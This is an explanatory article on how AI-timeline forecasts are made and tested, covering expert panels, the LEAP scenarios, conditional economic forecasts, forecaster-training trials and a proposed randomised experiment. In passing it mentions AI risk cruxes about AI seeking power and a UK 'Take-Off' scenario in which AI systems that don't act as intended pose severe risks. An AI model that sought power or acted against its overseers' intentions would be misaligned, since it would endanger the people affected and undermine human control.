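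Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Most of their disagreement about timing was over how long it would take to get from powerful AI to a world that AI controls, so a critic who attacked the sceptics' probability of powerful AI this century would have changed almost nothing.

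### What a small change can mean

A forecast that hardly moves under attack may already have been good. Someone who has heard the main objections before should have allowed for them, and by the conservation rule shouldn't expect to move in any particular direction on hearing them again. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had all thought about AI timelines for years, so three more hours were unlikely to turn up much. But risks of 20% and 0.12% can't both be good estimates from the same evidence, so at least one of the two groups was still far from a good estimate after eight weeks.

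The sceptics and the concerned group may both have been too attached to their views. Misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that beliefs about AI risk are partly social.

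A reader of the institute's summary argued that a complicated argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. The reader added that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, since their work matters most if they are right. That worry is reasonable, but the failure to persuade doesn't show which side was at fault. A good record on ordinary questions may be less useful for predicting an event without precedent, and a forecaster who relies heavily on precedent will be hard to persuade that such an event is coming.

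Critics may also have attacked inputs that didn't matter. Rosenberg and colleagues found that popular topics such as AI's near-term economic effects, and many measures of its abilities, were not strong cruxes. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could make AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power. Before a timeline debate, a forecaster can find the inputs that matter by doubling and halving each one and seeing how far the median and the tails move. Critics should spend most of their time on the inputs that move the forecast most.

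Criticism may be useful even when it doesn't change the forecast. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had done research with their opponents. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Two timeline forecasters might similarly learn that they disagree only about whether AI needs a new idea.

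The best check on entrenched views comes when an event that people said would change their forecasts happens. Kokotajlo has since judged that the world reached roughly stage four of his 2023 sketch a few months late, although without true continual learning. The three had said that at that point they would put the probability of AGI by 2027 at 90%, 75% and 30% (see the table above). Another commenter suspected that their actual probabilities were all lower. The delay might justify slightly lower numbers, since it left less time before the deadline. If a forecast fell further short, the forecaster would need to log either the later evidence that lowered it or the mistake in the original answer.

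## Giving a panel slow and fast scenarios to judge

Kokotajlo's short written scenario had six stages, and after each one he, Cotra and Erdil each estimated the chance of AGI by 2027. Survey organisers have since given longer scenarios to panels of hundreds of people, asking how likely each scenario is or what else would happen if it came true.

A timeline forecaster can combine the two. Suppose an organiser describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and the forecaster, whose median is 2036, answers as follows.

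| Scenario for 2030 | Probability of the scenario | Transformative AI by the end of 2036, in this scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25% | 15% |
| Moderate | 50% | 50% |
| Rapid | 25% | 85% |

The overall chance by the end of 2036 is 0.25 × 15% + 0.50 × 50% + 0.25 × 85%, or 50%. If the forecaster later raises the probability of the rapid scenario to 35% and cuts that of the slow one to 15%, the overall chance rises to 57%, although the last column hasn't changed. Two forecasters with different medians can compare tables to see which column they disagree about.

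The probabilities should add up to 100% only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover every possible outcome for 2030. The organiser also has to choose how many scenarios to write, how extreme to make them and how to check the answers. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, shows how hard this is.

### LEAP's panel and its three scenarios

LEAP has surveyed its panel about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists among its experts, alongside 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

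People who accept the invitation may differ from those who ignore it. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results hardly changed.

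The first wave described three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030.

| Ability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
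| Research | Literature reviews at PhD level, but few new solutions | Rapid improvements to solar cells or fusion reactor parts | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher slowly in some homes, with occasional help | Load one as fast as most people, in any US home | Clean up in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

The scenarios cover what AI can do, whether or not people use it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than that person's salary. Panelists choose whichever scenario best matches the world overall.

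### How slow the slow scenario was

When the institute published the results in November 2025, critics objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. One critic put the chance of AI reaching it by the end of 2030 well below 0.1%. No scenario described AI stalling near its 2025 level, and the critics worried that the label "slow" would lead people to treat that scenario's advances, such as robots that can load a dishwasher, as the minimum to expect.

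A co-author of the LEAP paper replied that the slow scenario was also the best match for any slower future, as the rapid one was for any faster future. More scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. Some respondents even thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

The reply addresses the missing futures but not the worry about anchoring. As one critic pointed out, nobody can tell from a single version of a question how much its wording influenced the answers. To find out, the organiser would have to give a random half of the panel a version with a lower floor and compare the two halves' answers.

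The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites METR's time horizons, the length of software tasks that AI completes about half the time, which rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That roughly meets the slow scenario's standard for software almost five years early, though benchmark tasks are more clearly defined than freelance work.

Each LEAP scenario combines research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics, which may not advance at the same rate. If software reached the rapid level while household robots stayed at the slow one, panelists who agreed on every fact could still choose different scenarios. An organiser interested in AI timelines would do better to build the scenarios around one ability, or to ask about each ability separately.

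### Why an expected share of 23% is not a 23% chance

Some LEAP questions have answers that anyone can look up. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 33% on the hard problems of the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The "rapid progress" scenario has no such score, so LEAP uses its future panel as the judge, asking what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030.

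On average, experts answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues originally reported the first figure as "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario, but respondents had estimated a share of people, not a probability.

Let p be a forecaster's probability of rapid progress. Let a be the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share who would choose it anyway if it didn't. Then

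expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Three forecasters with very different beliefs can all arrive at 23%.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress (p) | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Ben | 10% | 86% | 16% | 23% |
| Carla | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Only Ana's share equals her probability, because she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. Ben thinks rapid progress is unlikely but expects some panelists to see it whatever happens. Carla thinks it is much more likely but expects half the panel to miss it.

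The best answer also depends on the scoring. LEAP scored this question by squared error, which rewards people for giving the expected share. If it had used absolute error, Ana should have answered 0%, Ben 16% and Carla 5%, since those are the shares each thinks more likely than not. Few people will work this out during a survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted answering as if the question asked for a probability, and others probably did too, so the 23% combines answers to different questions.

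By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the paper and its announcement. Both now report that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute still defended the question, because people may never agree on which scenario came true, but a panel's votes can be counted and used to reward accurate forecasts. Asking about the panel also separates the forecast from the views of a stubborn individual who would call any future rapid. Each of the paper's five main findings also had other supporting evidence.

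These are good reasons to include a question that can be scored, but not to leave out the simpler question of how probable each scenario is. A critic proposed asking for that probability first, and then for the share of the panel that would recognise the scenario. Most readers want the first answer, even though nobody can score it objectively.

For the institute's next large survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) instead asked for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. This is a true probability that can be checked with a Brier score, but it still includes the chance that the panel chooses wrongly. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and thinks the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if it happened and 5% of the time if it didn't. Their answer should be 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 5%,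 or 13.5%.

The survey may also have anchored respondents' answers. Before answering, they read that LEAP's experts had expected about 30% of panelists to choose slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid. Those figures were shares of panelists, while the new question asked for probabilities. The economists' average probabilities were 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, so they didn't simply copy the numbers, but we don't know how they would have answered without seeing them.

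Estimates also depend on who is asked. LEAP gave its panel a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and the median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the original sample. The LEAP economists were different people, and most of them probably answered later, since the original survey began in October.

### What forecasters expect if progress is rapid

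Karger and colleagues used the scenarios mainly for conditional forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Everyone first forecast the US economy based on their own view of the future, then forecast it again for each scenario, assuming that scenario came true.

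| Group | Median forecast of annual growth, 2045 to 2049 | The same, if progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that in the rapid scenario, the economists expect the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% by 2050. They attribute about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

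A person's forecasts for each scenario have to be consistent with their overall forecast. For example, someone who expects growth above 3% in every scenario can't expect 2.5% overall. Karger and colleagues checked for such contradictions and invited people to correct them. After the checks, the growth results include 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public. Scenario exercises with a general audience are likely to lose many answers this way.

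The scenarios also let Karger and colleagues test how much of the experts' disagreement about growth came from disagreement about AI's capabilities. For growth up to 2050, only about 5% of the variation among all the experts lay between the rapid scenario and the other two combined. The rest, which includes each person's own uncertainty, remained after the scenario was fixed. This is contrary to the argument of an economist named Cunningham that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. If that were so, most of the variation would lie between the scenarios, and people would largely agree once they assumed the same one.

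This finding is weaker than it looks, because the scenarios fix AI's abilities only at the end of 2030. Two economists who assume the same abilities in 2030 may still disagree about AI in 2045, and the method counts that as disagreement about economic effects. The earlier growth forecasts have the opposite problem, because they run from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, before the date the scenarios describe. An organiser should choose outcomes that come after that date, but soon enough that the scenario is still a useful guide to AI's abilities.

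LEAP has used the same slow and rapid scenarios for other subjects. In LEAP's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophes in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years.

| Median expert forecast | If progress by 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
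| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress was rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert expected little change.

The fivefold rise in catastrophe risk cannot be attributed to speed alone, because a person who imagines rapid progress may also imagine fiercer competition between countries or weaker regulation, and these could raise the risk by themselves. Similarly, someone who gives an earlier timeline on the assumption that chip supply doubles may also be imagining unusually confident investors.

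### A test result as the scenario

A scenario can also be a single result that would show AI progress is speeding up. In 2025, METR ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters about a threefold acceleration in AI progress.

They measured progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

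| Assumption | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumption cut the gap between the groups from 12 points to 2.5, and nearly all the change came from the superforecasters. Assuming that AI beat people at day-long research tasks made little difference to either group's forecasts, because many participants already expected it by 2027. By conservation of expected evidence, a result that someone is nearly sure of can't raise their forecast much, so a scenario is more informative when its result would surprise the panel.

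The groups still disagreed widely about how acceleration would affect the world. They forecast four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use in one year. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. One reason may be that they pictured different scenarios, even though the threshold was a precise number. In their written reasons, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split.

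METR calls the results only suggestive. With eight experts, one person changing their mind can shift the median, and on several questions participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR's October 2026 estimate of Anthropic's speed-up doesn't settle the question, because it covers one company and uses a different measure.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Governments often use scenarios for planning without assigning them probabilities. The Government Office for Science published five scenarios in June 2026, grouped by how far AI has advanced by 2030.

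| AI in 2030 | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn (limited use, most harms contained) and Open Frontier (wider use, many harms uncontained) |
| As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth (people keep control and find new roles) and Transformation Economy (widespread job losses, with profits going abroad) |
| Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off (strong growth, but AI systems that don't act as intended pose severe risks) |

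The method dates from 2023, when more than 70 experts helped write the first set. The office took five important uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition makes job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty.

Civil servants use the scenarios to test whether a policy would work in each one. The report gives no likelihoods because the office considers AI's future too uncertain for them to be much help. The scenarios also assume that the UK government does not intervene, because the exercise is meant to test its policies.

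This is a reasonable way to make planners consider both slow and fast progress, as the equal lists of shocks do for forecasters. But a department deciding how much to spend on preparing for Take-Off still needs some idea of how likely it is, since its budget will imply a probability even if nobody states one.

A forecaster could assign probabilities to the three levels of ability in the table, after defining where each one ends. They would also need to add back any delay from British policy that they think would matter. The five scenarios themselves overlap, and the office expects the real future to mix elements of several, so a forecaster can't simply make the five probabilities add up to 100%. The experts also voted for variety, so Take-Off isn't 20% likely just because it is one of five scenarios.

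### Whether reading a fast scenario moves a date

None of these projects appears to have randomly assigned people to read different scenarios. Karger and colleagues asked everyone about all three, METR's participants answered with and without each assumption, and the British exercise collected no forecasts. The differences in the tables therefore show what people think would follow from rapid progress, but not whether reading about it makes them expect AI sooner. The psychology experiments on imagined events suggest that it might.

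LEAP could test this with little extra effort. In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute already asked when the rapid scenario and AGI would each arrive. Before a question like these, the institute could show a random third of the panel only a slow scenario, another third only a fast one, and the rest neither. The scenarios should contain no facts that are new to the panel, since new facts would be a good reason to change a date.

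The test would need a large panel because experts' dates vary widely. About 230 experts answered LEAP's economic survey in February 2026, which would make three groups of about 77. Suppose the typical wait is ten years and about two thirds of the experts give waits between 4 and 27 years. Comparing two of the groups would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, at the usual 5% significance level, only if one group's typical wait was nearly 60% longer than the other's, for example 16 years instead of ten. If everyone also gave a date beforehand, and the two sets of dates had a correlation of 0.8, the organiser could compare how much each group's dates changed and detect a difference of about a third with the same reliability.

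## Testing whether an exercise made forecasts more accurate

A test like that would show whether reading a scenario changes the dates people forecast. To find out whether the new dates are more accurate, an organiser needs questions that will resolve soon, and enough of them to separate skill from luck. Most pre-mortem experiments measured confidence but not accuracy. The best trials that did measure accuracy were about politics, not AI.

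### An hour of training and a year of forecasts

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Five university groups entered. The most successful, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to different methods, so its entry was also a set of experiments. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results from the first two years.

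In the first year, the project assigned 1,593 people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to think up new futures, question their assumptions, consider the best and worst cases, and avoid predicting too much change. It is closer to a pre-mortem or a list of shocks than probability training is. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

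The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made in the first week after a question opened. The tournament's scores add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so on a yes-or-no question they are twice those from the formula used earlier, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

| How people worked | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
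| Alone, but seeing other people's forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In teams | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

People chose which questions to answer, so Mellers and colleagues compared each person with others who had answered the same ones. Scenario training and probability training both improved accuracy over the year, and probability training improved it more. But the gap was small and depended on which people the researchers counted. Among those who worked alone and attempted more than 30 questions, the two kinds of training improved scores by about the same amount, 11% for scenario training and 10% for probability training.

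The benefit of scenario training seems to have faded as a question went on. In the middle two weeks, people with scenario training who worked alone scored 0.40, the same as untrained people, while those with probability training scored 0.36. In the last week, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams. Perhaps imagining more futures helps most when little is known, which would be encouraging for forecasting AI timelines. But these differences are small and could be due to chance.

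After the first year, the project stopped testing scenario training separately. Probability training continued to improve accuracy for people forecasting alone, by 12%, 6% and 7% in the next three years, and never took more than an hour. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that the training halved overconfidence over the following year. This was a small reduction in absolute terms, because forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points overall.

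By the fourth year, the training also covered political principles, one of which was to look out for wildcards, or shocks. Trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Those who had compared the event with similar past events tended to be more accurate, but there was no such tendency for wildcards and two other political principles when the three were grouped together. This is only a correlation, because forecasters chose the principles themselves, but it is the closest the project came to testing whether thinking about shocks helps.

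A surprising event can make good forecasting habits produce a bad score. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of December. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without a death. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, so the answer was "yes". Trained teams scored 1.44, where 2 is the worst possible score, and untrained people working alone scored 1.31. An organiser who had asked only that question would have concluded that training was harmful, but on average it helped across the 199 questions the project scored in its first two years.

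### Less noise, but hardly less bias

An exercise that asks about neglected accelerating shocks is meant to correct a bias, an error that usually goes in the same direction. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) worked out how much of the Good Judgment Project's gains came from less bias, better information, and less noise (random error).

They explain the difference between bias, information and noise with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads is 25%. Someone who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias. Someone who has seen the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation reflects information. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also say 50% or 0%, but that variation is noise.

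Satopää and colleagues analysed forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. The table shows how much each source of improvement reduced the Brier score.

| Change | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who worked alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training people who worked in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
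| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |

The project designed the training to reduce bias, but nearly all the improvement from training came from reduced noise. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias. The project had warned its teams about groupthink and encouraged members to question one another, so this result gives some support to having critics attack a forecast. Bias also mattered more in forecasts made longer before the answer was known, although the longest gap in the analysis was 60 days. The analysis covers only probability training, and scenario training may have worked differently.

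If people's random errors are unrelated, most of them cancel out when an organiser takes the median of a hundred forecasts, but a bias everyone shares remains. An exercise that reduced only random error could therefore make one person's forecast more accurate while barely improving a panel's median. If an exercise moved everyone's forecast a year earlier, the median would also move a year earlier, which could make it more or less accurate.

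The bias that Satopää and colleagues found was also the opposite of the one people suspect in AI forecasts. They arranged the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Change happened about 19% of the time, and most groups overestimated its probability, so a list of dramatic events might well have made their forecasts worse.

The results may also not carry over to AI dates for other reasons. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, whereas a timeline may cover decades. Forecasters could look up how often governments fall or ceasefires fail, but there is no agreement on what to compare transformative AI with. They also saw their scores throughout the year and could learn from them, while someone who forecasts when transformative AI will arrive will be scored on it once at most.

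### Too slow on AI and too fast on clean energy

The XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, is closer to the subject. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity and about technologies including AI. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

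Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither the specialists' nor the superforecasters' explanations materially changed the other side's views. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when no embarrassing result was due soon. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future. If the suspicion is right, an exercise could work well on next year's questions, which people expect to be scored, and fail on a date in the 2040s.

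By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table gives some results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* It shows the probability each group gave to what happened in AI, and each group's median forecast for the climate technologies.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | What happened |
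|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did, in July 2025 |
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% | Higher than expected |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | Higher than expected |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | Higher than expected |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 a kilogram | $3.50 a kilogram | $7.50 a kilogram |
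| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

On all six questions, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were therefore more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

An exercise that made everyone expect faster progress in every technology would have improved the AI forecasts and worsened the climate ones. An organiser who tested it only on AI would have called it a success, although it had not helped people tell fast technologies from slow ones. Someone with an exercise that always makes people expect slower progress could make the same mistake by testing it only on clean energy.

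Individual forecasters in the XPT also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or measures that change slowly. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. A trial of an exercise should compare participants' forecasts with both simple methods, because people who improve after an hour of writing may still do worse than they would by extending the trend.

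### When a higher probability is a better one

Because AI went on to win the gold medal, the superforecasters' Olympiad forecast would have scored better if they had given any higher probability. Whether a higher probability would have been a better forecast in 2022 depends on how likely the gold medal was then.

Let f be the forecast and p the true chance of the event. On the scale from 0 to 1, the expected Brier score is

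p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f²

If an exercise had raised the forecast from 2.3% to 10%, the score after a gold medal would have fallen from 0.955 to 0.810, an improvement of about 0.145. Without a gold medal, the score would have risen from 0.0005 to 0.0100, a loss of about 0.0095. Because the possible gain is about 15 times the possible loss, the change improves the expected score whenever the actual probability of a gold medal is above 6.15%.

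That figure is halfway between the two forecasts. For any change in a forecast, the new probability has a better expected score than the old one if it is closer to the true chance. An exercise can therefore move a forecast in the right direction and still make it worse by moving it too far. If the true chance had been 12%, going from 2.3% to 10% would have improved the expected score, but going to 30% would have worsened it.

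One gold medal can't show that the true chance was above 6.15%, since events with a 3% chance also happen. Over 20 unrelated questions of this kind, the higher forecast would have the better total score if at least two of the events happened, and the worse one otherwise. But a general improvement in language models raised all four AI scores in the table, so those results are closer to one independent surprise than to four.

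### What recent AI forecasts got wrong

A later survey drew people who expected much faster AI progress. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest, forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

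| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
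| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They were far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. A uniform shift towards faster change would have made some of these forecasts more accurate and others less so.

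The forecasters' reasons show which exercises might have helped. Many expected revenue to keep doubling or tripling, but it grew nearly fivefold, so asking how growth could speed up might have produced a better forecast. Many also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. This was a plausible reason to expect a delay, but it made the forecast worse. Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure, which included an OpenAI number from August 2024 that was already out of date. Listing possible shocks would not have corrected that.

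Epoch AI also compared people who expected the machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group made more aggressive forecasts for FrontierMath, but overall the two groups were about equally accurate, with the second very slightly ahead. A year of benchmark results therefore didn't show whose timelines were better. Someone may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the scores are weak evidence about whether machines can replace human workers.

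The forecasts that the writer Benjamin Todd scored in October 2026 erred more consistently. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

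Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. As a member of LEAP, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Todd also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. But Todd's forecast for AI companies' revenue in 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth so far. Even within AI, the size of the error depends on what people were forecasting.

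Todd gives two main reasons for the misses. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether that would last, so Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread how benchmark scores rise. They follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says later forecasts were more accurate. A list of accelerating shocks might have drawn attention to the faster trend, but wouldn't have corrected the misreading of the curve.

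In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI an anomaly because leading forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. Some experts Alexander spoke to don't agree that there is a problem. Repeated underestimates are a reason to move near-term AI forecasts earlier, but they aren't evidence that any particular exercise improves accuracy, because nobody randomly assigned these forecasters to do one.

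### How panels change without an exercise

LEAP's members also changed their views when they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 for the second time. On the rating scale, level 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' rise, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 in 2025 to level 8 nine months later.

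The Forecasting Research Institute reports no exercise between the two surveys. If it had run a workshop on accelerating shocks in January, comparing the surveys would have made the workshop look very persuasive, most of all among superforecasters, who may simply have had more catching up to do. We would need a group that skipped the workshop to estimate how much of the change would have happened anyway.

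### A trial that could settle the matter

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to exercises about delaying and accelerating AI and then scored their forecasts. Such a trial wouldn't be especially difficult to run, since the Good Judgment Project has shown that thousands of volunteers will forecast for months in return for a small payment and a place on a leaderboard.

1. The organiser writes perhaps 60 questions that will have answers within two years. Half are about AI, and half are about other technologies, such as batteries, hydrogen, gene therapy and carbon capture. Each asks whether some measure will finish clearly above its recent trend, so "yes" always means unexpectedly fast progress.
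2. Everyone reads the same summary of recent news and records a probability for each question.
3. A computer assigns each person at random to one of four groups. For 45 minutes, one group lists events that could delay each technology, another lists events that could speed it up, and a third lists equal numbers of both. The control group spends the same time writing about how each quantity is measured.
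4. Everyone forecasts again the same day, before any news arrives.
5. When the answers are known, the organiser compares how far each group moved, and separately whether its Brier scores improved.

The control group needs a task too, because effort alone may make forecasts more accurate. In the Good Judgment Project's first year, trained people updated their forecasts more often than untrained people, which accounted for a small part of their advantage in accuracy. The organiser should also choose the questions by a published rule. Otherwise, someone who expects AI to surprise people could pick the measures most likely to rise suddenly, perhaps without noticing.

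Questions about other technologies help detect an exercise that merely pushes all forecasts in the same direction. In the invented results below, every forecaster initially gives unexpectedly fast progress a 15% chance on every question. It then occurs on 30% of the AI questions and 5% of the others.

| Group | Forecast on AI | Forecast on other technologies | Brier score on AI | Brier score on the others | Average |
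|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 15% | 15% | 0.233 | 0.058 | 0.145 |
| Delays only | 10% | 10% | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| Accelerating events only | 25% | 25% | 0.213 | 0.088 | 0.150 |
| Both | 25% | 10% | 0.213 | 0.050 | 0.131 |

On the AI questions alone, listing only accelerating events produces forecasts as accurate as listing both kinds. Across all the questions, either one-sided exercise makes forecasts less accurate than doing no exercise. The two-sided group does best because its members raise their AI forecasts and lower their forecasts for the other technologies. A useful exercise would have to produce both changes, but real people might not respond this way. If the two-sided group's forecasts ended up close to the control group's on every question, listing equal numbers of both kinds of events would be fair but wouldn't make forecasts more accurate.

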